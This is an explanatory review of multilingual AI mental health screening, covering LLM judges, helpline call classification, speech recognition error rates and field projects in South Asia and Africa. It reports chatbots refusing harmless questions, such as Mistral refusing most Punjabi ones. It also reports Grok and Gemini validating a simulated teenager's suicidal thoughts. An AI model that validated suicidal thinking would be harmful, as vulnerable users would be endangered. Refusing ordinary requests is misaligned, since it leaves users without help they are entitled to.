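They conclude that changing a character's nationality and language weakens the clinical signs in its dialogue, but acknowledge that the judges could be at fault instead. Their results suggest that the judges are at fault. All five read the same Bengali interviews, and two ranked the characters correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, so the interviews must have contained signs of severity that a capable reader could detect. GPT-4o-mini also conducted the interviews and may have found its own style of questioning easy to follow, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost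 as well without that advantage.

No clinician or native speaker checked the dialogues. The characters' symptoms came from an English description, so a Bengali character presumably reported low mood and poor sleep in translated textbook terms, whereas a woman in rural Bangladesh might talk about *tension* or a racing heart. Real patients would probably be harder to judge, so the small models' failures are a useful warning to anyone who wants to run such a model on a clinic's own computer. The large models' success is weak evidence that they would judge real patients correctly. Newer versions have replaced the Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models in the table.

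### The same helpline calls in Arabic and English

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test because it starts from real calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Callers speak the Levantine dialect of Arabic. During each call the operator asks a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, and the team used the answers to label the calls. A call counted as high risk if the caller had thought of a method, had some intention of acting or had a plan.

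The recordings stayed at the helpline, where software transcribed them and removed names, so the team received only the text. The team used a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, to translate every transcript into English. It then trained five LLMs from 2024 to classify the calls, once on the Arabic and once on the English, with the same training calls and the same 60 test calls each time. The table shows how many of the 18 high-risk calls in the test each model found.

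| Model | Arabic transcript | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 |
| AceGPT 8B (built for Arabic) | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT 70B (built for Arabic) | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 |

Four of the five classifiers found more high-risk callers after translation. The same four also had a higher F1 averaged over the two classes, so they weren't just flagging more people. Translation seems to have helped, or at least done no harm. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' much larger amount of English training data made up for what translation lost. The translator was also bigger than any of the classifiers, and may have made sense of some of the garbled speech.

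With only 18 callers, one call moves sensitivity by more than five percentage points, and the plausible range for the best English result, 16 out of 18, is 67 to 97 per cent. All five models were tested on the same 18 calls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate sets of calls would be. Nobody measured how accurate the Arabic transcripts were, and any errors in them would have carried over into the English versions.

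The comparison also leaves out 29 of the 438 transcripts, nearly 7 per cent, because their English translations came out incomplete or malformed. The team was right to remove them from the Arabic set too, since a fair comparison needs matched sets. In a working service, the tool would have no usable English text for those callers.

After training on 237 labelled local calls, AceGPT 70B found 12 of the 18 high-risk callers in the Arabic transcripts, up from none. Llama 3.3, reading English, went from 11 to 16. The untrained scores don't isolate the effect of language, because the models differ as well as the texts.

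The averaged F1 can also hide the fact that a tool is useless. One model in the study flagged every caller as at risk and scored 34 out of 100, and another flagged nobody as high risk and scored 41. A helpline choosing between tools needs to know how many at-risk callers each one misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### Suicidal messages to current chatbots

Recognising the danger in a suicidal message and replying well is a different task for a chatbot from sorting whole calls. No preprint up to late 2026 appears to test models from 2025 or 2026 with suicidal messages in Hinglish, romanised text or a regional dialect, or to compare their replies to such messages across African languages. Companies and clinics may have run such tests privately, but there is no failure rate to quote for suicidal messages in Hinglish.

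The detailed crisis tests are mostly in English. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an LLM played people such as a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts in long conversations with chatbots that included Grok 4.3 and Gemini. Grok gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. Gemini described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and then suggested distractions. Both replies were warm and fluent, so a rater would have to read Bengali well to spot a similar failure in that language. The results from the invented patients suggest that a small automated judge wouldn't be good enough. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five LLMs on more than 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets, covering six kinds of crisis, but comparing languages was not among its stated aims.

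*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Claude the same request for emotional support in six languages. All six replies asked directly about self-harm and recommended professional help, but only the German one included a telephone number. One prompt can't establish a pattern, though a missing helpline number is easy to check for and fix. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked AI platforms what crisis resources exist for suicidal thoughts, in seven languages including Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. Native speakers translated the questions, and the study examined which websites the answers cited. These questions name the problem explicitly. A model has less information when someone writes *Jeene ka mann nahi karta* ("I don't feel like living"), and less still when the phrase is misspelt.

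*AfriGuard* (2026), which covers harmful prompts in general, compared prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. Strong general models kept much of their English performance, but guardrail models, the small classifiers that developers place in front of a chatbot to catch dangerous messages, did much worse in the African languages. A crisis detector is a similar classifier, so this suggests indirectly that low-cost detectors may also do worse in these languages.

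*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the models' internal signals rather than their answers. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10 per cent of the signal that accompanies refusal in English. The two findings needn't conflict, because the studies cover different languages and models, and a weak signal may still be enough to produce a refusal. Neither finding answers the question about suicidal messages, because refusing to talk is itself a poor response to someone in crisis.

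Models can also misjudge urgency when the language changes. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) asked Llama 3.2, a superseded model from 2024, to rate emergencies in different languages. The model's urgency rating for the same gas leak varied with the language of the description, while human raters, working in languages including Bengali and Hindi, largely agreed with one another.

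The missing test would not be hard to build. Helpline workers who speak Hinglish could write the messages from scratch, in their own spelling, and then write English versions. They would need to include everyday exaggerations such as *mar gaya yaar* ("I'm dead, mate"), so that a model couldn't pass by treating every message as an emergency. Clinicians who read both languages would rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The set would have to be fairly large, because a model that handled 100 messages correctly could still have a failure rate as high as 3%.

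### General tests in Indian languages

Without a crisis test, general tests give some idea of where problems are likely. The widest, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), covers 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and false health claims. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent the translations, in each language's own script, to ten models released between late 2023 and May 2025, all now superseded. GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. None of the nine prompt categories covers suicide or self-harm.

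Their main finding is that a model's answers to a prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because one odd label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If a model behaved identically in every language and the judge, GPT-4o, mislabelled one answer in eight at random, all 12 labels would match only about 20 per cent of the time (0.875 to the twelfth power). GPT-4o may well have been less accurate than that, since its published agreement with human raters implies that they labelled roughly a quarter of the answers differently. A less strict measure of consistency ranged from 58 per cent for Mistral 7B to 85 per cent for Grok-3.

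Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found more ambiguous answers and refusals in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi and Marathi. Part of the difference may come from the test's limit of 200 tokenizer pieces per answer. Scripts that split into more pieces fit fewer words within that limit, and raters had instructions to count incomplete answers as ambiguous. The limit is a less likely explanation for refusals of harmless questions. Mistral refused 62 per cent of these in Punjabi, and a health tool that did the same would be of little use to Punjabi speakers, even if it were safe.

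IndicSafe contains no romanised or mixed text, but Indi-RomCoM, by Das and colleagues, does. One of its seven tasks, deciding whether a message is toxic, is close to moderation work. Most models scored below 50 per cent on it, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The scoring probably explains some of this, because the test required an exact match with the expected label, so a model that gave the right answer in other words would have failed.

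The benchmark also measured whether models followed the instruction to reply in the same language mixture as the question. Claude Opus 4.6 switched to English in 36 per cent of replies and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 45 per cent. Both date from 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, switched almost every time. Someone who writes to a counselling chatbot in Hinglish may understand a reply in formal English but feel less like continuing.

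Mixing languages may matter less than the underlying language. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), three small models from 2024 answered questions about a passage in English, Hindi and Hinglish. Llama 3.1 8B gave answers faithful to the passage 86 per cent of the time in English and 24 per cent in both Hindi and Hinglish. The other two fell from 61 and 82 per cent to under 6. Some of the drop is probably due to the scoring, which counted how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, so a correct English reply to a Hindi question would have failed. Nearly half of the Hindi questions also had no English counterpart in the test, and the Hinglish was produced by a program that replaced Hindi words with English ones from a dictionary. The similar rates in Hindi and Hinglish are more informative than the size of the drop from English. Newer models have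 since replaced all three.

### Tests with dialects of English

African American English has had more of these tests than any other dialect, and they show how much the result can depend on how the dialect text was produced. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Reward models score possible answers while a chatbot is being trained, and so shape how it behaves. A rule-based program rewrote 1,843 test items from standard English into the dialect. On the rewritten items, the models' agreement with the correct preference fell by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

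Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models scored dialect text lower. On the rule-made text, all 17 models favoured standard English, mostly by a wide margin. On 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in the dialect, paired with human translations into standard English, only six of them did. The models may have been reacting to the awkwardness of the rewritten sentences as much as to the dialect. The second comparison is also weak because those texts came without a question for the models to consider.

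*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which artificial dialect made models' problems look smaller than they were, so artificial dialect can evidently mislead in either direction. This study therefore began with 17,479 real tweets in the dialect, had an LLM translate them into standard English and back, and compared all three versions. If a model gives a tweet and its back-translation the same label but gives the standard English a different one, the dialect is a more likely cause than a change in meaning. Without this back-translation check, six open models from 2024 and 2025 gave a tweet and its standard English version different sentiment labels in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs. For Google's Gemma 3, the most consistent of the six, the check raised agreement only from 85 to 87 per cent, so translation errors explain little of its inconsistency. Five of the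 six models also preferred a standard English continuation of one dialect sentence to a natural dialect one.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) avoids translation by placing real conversations between people and chatbots before identical questions, such as whether a given symptom needs a doctor. Llama 3 70B, from 2024 and now superseded, answered just under half of the medical questions differently after conversations with Black users than after those with White users, and was more likely overall to tell Black users to seek care. The model was already unsure about these questions, so the share would be lower for ordinary questions.

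The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, and Kearney and colleagues grouped users by ethnicity, not dialect, so the way people write may not be the cause. The same method could work for Hinglish. Researchers could ask the same question about sleep or low mood after chats on matched subjects in English, Hindi and Hinglish. They would need real chats from people who write in Hinglish, and permission to use them.

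## Studies that record speakers directly

Even a realistic test set of typed chats leaves out people who speak a language but don't write it. A Santali speaker in Jharkhand who writes in Hindi can describe her illness in Santali only by speaking, in a clinic or a voice note. Chittagonian speakers mostly write in standard Bengali. Patients who can't read need someone to read the PHQ-9 to them, and the only text a tool could analyse afterwards is a transcript of the conversation.

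Typing up an hour of a clinical interview takes five to eight hours, according to *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025). Few clinics can spare that time, so tools use speech recognition, and a screening model then scores whatever words the recogniser produces.

### From a misheard idiom to a missed case

Nigerian Pidgin is an English-based language spoken across Nigeria. In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) point out that its speakers may say *my head dey heavy* when they are tired or low. Suppose a patient tells a screening app, "My head dey heavy, I no fit sleep", meaning that her head feels heavy and she can't sleep, and adds that most days are like this.

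A recogniser trained mainly on standard English might transcribe "My head dey heavy, I no fit sleep" as "My head they heavy, I know fit sleep", replacing two words with others that sound similar. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, found that errors made up about 10 per cent of the transcripts of recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents. Most were substitutions, often of verbs and names, and here too the wrong word usually sounded like the right one.

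The screening model receives only the transcript. A clinician who heard the patient would give her perhaps 2 points for sleep and 2 for tiredness on the PHQ-9. The model may give 0 for both, because the transcript has *know* instead of *no* and "they heavy" doesn't seem to describe her. If her other answers add up to 7, the clinician's total is 11 and the model's is 7, so with a cut-off of 10 the model misses her. An LLM trained on Pidgin might work out what she said, but a phrase list couldn't.

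The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

100 × (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Inserted words count as errors, so the word error rate can exceed 100 per cent. The patient spoke eight words and the recogniser got two wrong, which is a rate of 25 per cent. If it had written "Me head dey heavy, I no fit to sleep", the rate would also be 25 per cent, but her score wouldn't change. The rate doesn't measure whether errors matter clinically, so in *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians compare what a patient said with what the recogniser wrote and rate how much the difference changes their understanding of the patient's condition, from 0 (no change) to 2 (a change with significant clinical impact).

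Some studies find that speech recognition errors do little harm. In *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (2024), an error rate of about 12 per cent barely affected software that classified emotions. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) found that even a high error rate did little to hinder the detection of Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture, because most of the frequent errors fell on "stopwords", common words that carry little content. But standard English stopword lists include *no* and *not*. Losing these words does little harm in a picture description, but in a screening interview it can make a patient who denies a symptom appear to report it.

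### Error rates in clinical recordings

Kumar and colleagues report the error rates most relevant to psychiatry. They used mobile phones to record 162 conversations between patients and doctors or therapists in the busy wards and outpatient rooms of an Indian teaching hospital for psychiatric and neurological illness. The conversations were in Indian English, Hindi and Kannada, a major language of southern India. The team transcribed the recordings with eight speech recognisers and compared the results with transcripts made by people. The table shows the word error rates, in per cent, for five of the eight.

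| Recogniser | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14 | 19 | 35 |
| Saarika 2.5 (Sarvam AI) | 34 | 39 | 54 |
| Gemma 3n (Google, runs on small devices) | 40 | 48 | 91 |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 47 | 72 | 99 |
| Google speech-to-text | 75 | 86 | 95 |

Gemini was far ahead, and Google has since released newer versions, so the best current systems probably do better. The gap between products matters more to a clinic than any single figure. A clinic that has to keep recordings on its own computers can't use Gemini. It could run Whisper locally, but Whisper got nearly every Kannada word wrong or left it out.

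*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) quotes an error rate of about 2.6 per cent for Whisper on clean recordings of people reading English aloud. Accent explains only part of the jump to 47 per cent. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used WhisperX, a program built on Whisper, to transcribe 1,108 recorded visits to American primary care doctors. On the 92 visits that also had a manual transcript, the error rate was 45.2 per cent. That figure is probably too high, partly because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about noises, but this software evidently struggles with ordinary clinic recordings whatever the speaker's accent.

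Saarika's median error rate was higher on patients' speech (57 per cent) than on doctors' (50 per cent). Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because patients give short, broken answers, sit further from the microphone, and use more local words. The gap is plausible, but its size is doubtful because splitting the recordings by speaker probably added errors. In every language, Saarika's error rate was lower on the whole recordings than on either speaker separately.

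They also report more errors for patients without a degree (43 per cent) than for graduates (38 per cent). Much of that gap comes from language, because Saarika performed best in English and two-thirds of the English recordings were of graduates, against about a quarter of the Hindi ones and a fifth of the Kannada ones. Among English speakers, graduates had a slightly higher error rate. The difference was sizeable only in Kannada, at 54 per cent against 49. The Hindi figures are also a poor guide to northern India, because nearly three-quarters of the Hindi recordings were of patients from the south.

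Such a transcript also needs to show who said what. If software attributes the doctor's question "Do you feel hopeless?" to the patient, the transcript may suggest a symptom the patient never reported. *DASHA* (2026) addresses this problem in community health care in rural India, where a single distant microphone records people who talk over one another and mix Hindi with English. *DASHA* also notes that standard metrics average errors over a whole conversation, so they don't show whether a system fails when speakers switch languages.

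### Dialects and tribal languages

No comparable clinical recordings exist for Santali or Bhojpuri, a language of northern India that many people count as a dialect of Hindi. The closest evidence comes from recordings of people describing pictures. In *SraVaani 1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recogniser on 65 Indian languages and dialects, including 44 that none of its three rivals (from Google, Sarvam AI and the research group AI4Bharat) officially supports. The table shows word error rates in per cent.

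| Language | SraVaani | Best of three rivals | Test audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.0 | 13.8 | 51.6 hours |
| Bhojpuri | 34.8 | 45.0 | 2.1 hours |
| Chakma | 51.2 | 104.4 | 65 minutes |
| Santali | 57.3 | 57.9 | 7 minutes |
| Nyishi | 93.9 | 90.7 | 8 minutes |
| Garo | 9.5 | 69.4 | 64 minutes |

Chakma is closely related to Chittagonian, so its row is the best available hint of how speech recognisers would handle a patient from Chittagong. Even the better systems get more than half the words wrong in Santali. At that error rate, a transcript of the woman in Jharkhand describing her sleep, appetite and mood might not contain a usable sentence about any of them.

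These comparisons exaggerate some gaps. The Hindi figure averages eight sets of recordings, several of them clean recordings of people reading aloud, while the others come from a single set of spontaneous descriptions. Pulikodan and colleagues left out languages with less than six minutes of test audio because a few sentences could move the rate by tens of points, and Santali was only just over that limit. The result for Garo, a tribal language of north-eastern India, is better than the one for Hindi, which is hard to believe. Garo's training and test recordings came from the same collection, so similar descriptions may have appeared in both.

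Spelling also inflates the error rates, because a recogniser is marked wrong for writing a word in an accepted variant spelling. *Voice of India* (2026) used a measure that accepts such variants, and on its test most systems still exceeded 20 per cent, often taken as the limit for practical use. The best of them, Sarvam Audio, had error rates of 20.9 per cent on Bhojpuri and 24.8 per cent on Maithili, another northern language with many millions of speakers.

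Training data explain a good deal. SraVaani was trained on 3,615 hours of transcribed Hindi, between 100 and 1,000 hours of Santali, and less than one hour each of 24 other languages. It was also trained on untranscribed speech in 105 languages, including Gondi and Bhili but not Ho or Mundari. Mundari had about 1.1 million speakers in the 2011 census, according to *AdiBhashaa* (2025).

### Mixed speech and the problem of script

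Error rates are least reliable for code-mixed speech, because the two languages may use different scripts. *REMORA* (2026), a study of a voice assistant that helps people remember things, reports an error rate of 77.36 per cent on mixed Hindi and English. The reference transcripts were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, while the recogniser wrote in Latin letters. The scoring program compared characters, so it counted correctly recognised words as wrong. *REMORA* therefore treats the figure as an upper limit, not as an error rate for Hindi-English.

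The size of this effect depends on how much speakers mix languages. Kumar and colleagues quote a patient who says in Hindi that he passes two hours every evening with a little alcohol. The first sentence of the quote has 29 words, six of them English in origin: *time* (twice), *problem*, *addiction*, *alcohol* and *pass*. The transcribers wrote all six in Devanagari. A recogniser that identified every word correctly but wrote those six in Latin letters would have an error rate of 21 per cent on that sentence. Kumar and colleagues describe removing punctuation and standardising numbers before scoring but don't mention converting scripts, so their Hindi error rates may include some errors of this kind.

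An LLM used for screening can read *problem* in either script, but a phrase list that contains only one version will miss the other. Some developers still remove mixed speech from the training data, much as PARAM-1's developers did with text. Pulikodan and colleagues discarded mixed transcripts before the final stage of training. SraVaani writes each transcript in the script of the language it identifies as the main one, so if it identifies the wrong language, the whole transcript will be in the wrong script.

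### Recording people with depression

More than half of the results that *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* reviewed (73 of 129) came from one corpus of American English interviews or its extensions. Even a few new recordings in almost any other language are therefore useful. They can show that people will talk to an app about their mood and that a method runs from start to finish, and they can reveal which idioms come up. If one speaker in ten uses an idiom, a random group of 48 speakers has a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one who does.

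These studies can't provide reliable error rates, though, because a dozen or so depressed speakers are too few to estimate a tool's sensitivity precisely. Volunteers also differ from the people who would eventually use the tool, and recording more volunteers doesn't remove that difference.

*Depression Detection on Malay Dialects Using GPT-3* (Hayati, Ali and Rosli, 2022), an early study of this type, analysed the speech of people from Kuala Lumpur and the states of Pahang and Terengganu. The researchers interviewed 53 adults, transcribed the answers, standardised the pronouns and removed very common words, according to a summary in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Applications* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2024). They gave up to ten labelled examples to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that has long been obsolete. GPT-3 did best on the Kuala Lumpur speakers and worst on the other two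 dialects combined.

Kuala Lumpur speech probably resembles the online Malay in GPT-3's training data, so the result is plausible. But the Beck Depression Inventory classed only 11 of the 53 participants as depressed, and those 11 were spread over three dialects, so one or two people could have determined how the dialects ranked. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* reports an accuracy of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.67. Labelling all 53 "not depressed" would have given an accuracy of 0.79, but would have missed every depressed participant. Pronouns vary between Malay dialects, so removing them while preparing the text also removed some of what the study set out to test.

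GENSCORE, the Nigerian Pidgin pilot by Olufadewa and colleagues, is more recent and reports much higher scores. Adults aged 18 to 40 recorded 432 spoken answers to prompts such as "tell me about a time you had restful sleep", each linked to one of the nine PHQ-9 questions. A team of psychologists, linguists and native speakers rated each answer from 0 to 3 and noted the meaning of any idiom. Olufadewa and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on most of the answers and tested them on the rest. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced, gave the same rating as the team for 94.5 per cent of the test answers. Google's Gemma 3 4B reached 82.7 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini 71.8 per cent.

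The paper reports an accuracy of 94.5 per cent, but a single run on its 42 test answers couldn't produce that figure, because 39 right is 92.9 per cent and 40 right is 95.2 per cent. The other two accuracies don't fit 42 answers either. The smallest test set that could produce all three has 110 answers, a number the paper doesn't mention. An average over several runs could explain the percentages, but the paper describes no repeated runs. The three parts of the data also add up to 431, one short of the total. Even with 40 of 42 answers right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 99 per cent.

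Nobody tested the models before fine-tuning them, so the paper has no baseline to support its conclusion that fine-tuning on local data made the difference. GPT-4.1 may already have understood Pidgin well, since much of the vocabulary comes from English. A comparison would have needed only the original models and the same 42 answers.

The labels are also a problem because they are the team's ratings of single answers, not diagnoses or the speakers' own PHQ-9 scores. The PHQ-9 asks how often a symptom occurred in the past two weeks, which a story about one restful night doesn't show. The 94.5 per cent therefore measures how well GPT-4.1 learned to rate answers as the annotators did. Whether those ratings identify depressed people remains untested. If everybody answered all nine prompts, the answers came from 48 people. The paper doesn't state whether the team kept each person's answers together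 when dividing the data, so the models may have trained on other answers from the people they were tested on.

The models also worked from cleaned-up transcripts with standardised spelling, and the paper reports no word error rate. A working app would have to start from audio, and speech recognition can mistake *no* for *know*. GENSCORE's most solid contribution is its annotated list of idioms, which developers could use to test a speech recogniser.

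Perez-Toro and colleagues had far more recordings, about 4,500, from people with recurrent depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Each speaker talked about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and filled in the PHQ-8. Whisper transcribed the answers, which averaged only about 30 words. The team trained seven language models to separate people who scored 10 or more from those who scored lower.

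To compare groups fairly, the team limited every experiment to 208 recordings, balanced in different ways, and used 15 per cent of them for testing. The table shows the average result across the seven models. Each model's result is the average of the percentage of high scorers and the percentage of low scorers it classified correctly, so guessing gives 50.

| Recordings balanced by | English | Spanish | Dutch |
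|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 62 | 68 | 61 |
| Severity and age | 65 | 51 | 58 |
| Severity and gender | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| Severity, age and gender | 58 | 57 | 55 |

Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that the models generally did best in English, then Spanish, then Dutch. That order holds only in the last row of their results, where the gaps are tiny, and each language comes first in at least one row. With about 31 test recordings, one recording changes a result by about three points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. All three languages also have plenty of digital text. The speakers were all already patients, so the study can't show how well a tool would work for undiagnosed people.

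The paper quotes error rates of 2.6 to 5.3 per cent for Whisper, but these come from clean read speech, and nobody measured the rate on these recordings. A 30-word answer would contain one or two errors at 5 per cent, and 13 or 14 at the 45 per cent found in the American clinic recordings. At that higher rate, the differences between languages could come from Whisper's errors.

Depression can change the pitch, loudness and pace of speech, so one way to avoid transcription is to analyse the voice instead of the words. Binu, Jose and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Analysis of Speech Depression Detection*, recorded 132 people in India who were fluent in English and Malayalam, the language of Kerala. Each person read aloud 22 English sentences and their Malayalam translations, so the speakers were the same in both languages.

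The result is weak, however. Binu and colleagues call the model's 76 per cent accuracy on English and Malayalam together impressive, but a program that always answered "not depressed" would be right about 74 per cent of the time on the PHQ-9, because 98 of the 132 speakers counted as not depressed. Each person also contributed 44 recordings, so if some went into training and others into testing, the model could have recognised voices from its training data. Perez-Toro and colleagues avoided this by using each speaker's recordings only for training or only for testing, but Binu and colleagues don't mention doing so. Reading sentences aloud also excludes people who can't read, who are the people who most need a speech-based tool.

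A voice model can also learn from recording conditions. If patients are recorded in a ward with a ceiling fan and healthy volunteers in a quiet office, the model can use the sound of the fan to predict depression. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) investigates misleading cues in clinical speech datasets, and notes that most studies of depression focus on accuracy, which can't reveal them. Researchers can check for the problem by training the same model on only the pauses between words. If it still appears to detect depression, it's probably responding to the recording conditions.

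## Field studies and deployed tools

In the recording studies, nobody's treatment depended on the software's transcripts or predictions, but in a clinic it might. A counsellor who reads a garbled transcript may notice the mistake and ask the patient again, or may trust the transcript. Only a study in a working service can show which happens more often, and most of the projects described here are still preparing such studies.

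### Para-counsellors in Bangladesh

Bangladesh has roughly one therapist for every 85,000 people, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed leads project pioneering culturally grounded AI for mental health* (2026). Para-counsellors, who have between a few weeks and a month of training, do much of the front-line work. They see each client for up to six sessions and refer those who need more help to a psychologist, a psychiatrist or a telephone service. Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has $1.8 million from the Wellcome Trust, a health charity, to build and test an AI assistant for para-counsellors over two years. They will use it to prepare for sessions and make sense of what clients tell them. The assistant never communicates with clients, and para-counsellors can edit or discard whatever it suggests.

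That article and a November version, the University of Toronto's *U of T-led project explores use of AI to assist mental health*, both begin with a client who can't sleep or stop worrying and calls the feeling *manoshik chap*. The words literally mean "mental pressure", and the university translates them as "tension". They carry economic, social and spiritual meanings, which an LLM may reduce to "anxiety" or "depression". If a housemaid has *manoshik chap* because the rent is due and her husband has lost his job, an assistant that labels her anxious may suggest breathing exercises. The project's guidelines for para-counsellors suggest talking about budgeting or savings for money problems.

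The example is a plausible illustration, not a test result, and the team's technical paper doesn't test it either. *Enhancing Mental Health Counseling Support in Bangladesh using Culturally-Grounded Knowledge* (Hasan, SP and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving LLMs local knowledge. In one, the program searched a set of past cases and gave the model up to three similar ones along with the question. In the other, it searched a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements. One chain in the graph runs from economic hardship to sleep loss to a feeling of spiritual affliction. Para-counsellors, psychologists, psychiatrists and people who had lived with mental illness chose the links together in a workshop.

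A panel drawn from similar groups rated the advice of four models, all now superseded, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average ratings across the models.

| What the panel rated | With similar past cases | With the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Analysis of the problem | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Practical guidance | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Suggested treatment | 2.50 | 1.75 |
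| Attention to family, money and surroundings | 2.63 | 2.25 |

Ratings improved in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and category and got worse in none. The smallest gain was in attention to family, money and surroundings, which make up much of the meaning of *manoshik chap*. But every model had some local material when it answered, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary chatbot misreads the term.

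The comparison between the two methods has problems too. The graph supplied up to 23 items for each answer, while the other method supplied three past cases, so the extra material may have helped more than the way the team organised it. Some of the raters may also have helped to build the graph, and the paper doesn't mention hiding from them which method produced each answer. Every rating in the paper's breakdown by category is a whole or half number, which suggests two scores per rating or heavy rounding.

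Hasan and colleagues also used software to score the answers by their similarity to a reference text, but these scores were a poor substitute for the panel's ratings. On one such measure, three of the four models scored lower with the graph. The score fell most for Google's Gemma 3, the model whose panel ratings improved most.

The cases come from people who are almost entirely missing from other mental health data. Para-counsellors at the Sajida Foundation, a Bangladeshi non-profit, had written 402 case records in Bengali, and the final set includes 69 of them. Of these 69 clients, 65 were women, 40 could at most sign their names, and 15 worked as housemaids, so few of them would ever appear in a corpus of public posts.

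The para-counsellors wrote the records in their own words, though, and the reviewers corrected spelling and grammar as they removed names. Either group could have changed a Chittagonian phrase into standard Bengali. The reviewers also marked a case as incomplete if it lacked a clear path from cause to outcome, which may have removed clients who stopped coming. The paper describes the 69 clients but not the other 333, so a reader can't check who dropped out.

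The two-year study will evaluate usability, safety and cultural relevance, according to *Culturally Aligned Generative AI to Support Para-Counselors in Low-Resource Mental Health Settings*, a page by mPower, one of the project's Bangladeshi partners. These measures can show whether para-counsellors find the assistant useful and whether it gives bad advice. To find out whether clients recover sooner, the team would also need to follow clients whose para-counsellors work without the assistant.

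### What Indian students said about language

Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Socio-Cultural Challenges and Opportunities in Designing Mental Health Chatbots for Adolescents*, surveyed 278 young people in India and interviewed 12 of them. They recruited through social media and school administrators. Respondents were 14 to 23 years old, but only 12 per cent were under 18. About three-quarters were female, and 87 per cent owned a smartphone. By comparison, under half of rural women in the government's household survey owned a mobile phone of any kind.

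Each interviewee picked an imaginary problem, such as failing a university entrance exam, searched the web for help with it, and then discussed it with a chatbot. The team had built the chatbot on GPT-4o-mini and instructed it to keep its replies under 50 words and ask one question at a time.

The survey's main result on language is that 94 per cent of respondents preferred English. But the survey was itself in English, so people who read English poorly were unlikely to finish it. Suppose 400 students who prefer English and 600 who prefer Hindi see the link. If 60 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second complete the survey, there will be 240 responses from the first group and 18 from the second. Then 93 per cent of respondents would prefer English, compared with 40 per cent of all the students who saw the link.

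The interviews were also in English. Sehgal and colleagues include only one sentence from them about language, saying that participants wanted tools to cater to "diverse linguistic backgrounds". They don't report how many participants wanted this or which languages they had in mind. Their recommendation that chatbots use local languages may well be right, but their data offer little support for it. They acknowledge that the sample was mainly urban and female, and that a design that suits these users may not suit rural or tribal communities.

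The same selection affects the finding that 69 per cent preferred typing to a chatbot and 7 per cent preferred speaking. One interviewee was happy to text anywhere but would use voice only in her room. For a student who types English easily, text is more private. A Santali speaker who writes only in Hindi has to give up her own language to get that privacy, and a survey of English speakers can't show whether she would choose text or voice.

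A quarter of the respondents had talked to a chatbot about their feelings or problems, and 77 per cent of those, about 54 people, found it helpful. The study didn't track whether they got better. One interviewee who searched the web found a helpline that served California, and a chatbot fluent in Hindi could also suggest a helpline for the wrong place.

### Languages offered and languages tested

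A developer can add a language to a tool's menu in an afternoon by connecting translation software. Measuring how often the tool goes wrong for people who speak that language takes speakers, clinicians and more time. Developers usually announce the number of languages offered.

BandhuCare is a good example of the gap, although it is a cancer tool rather than a mental health one. Christian Medical College in Vellore, southern India, is developing it with IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute, for people with head and neck cancer. It answers questions between hospital visits, asks about symptoms and summarises patients' diaries for their doctors. If the diaries mention distress, the hospital can involve a psychologist earlier. IIIT Hyderabad's *Between Appointments* reports that the tool supports eight Indian languages, in speech and text.

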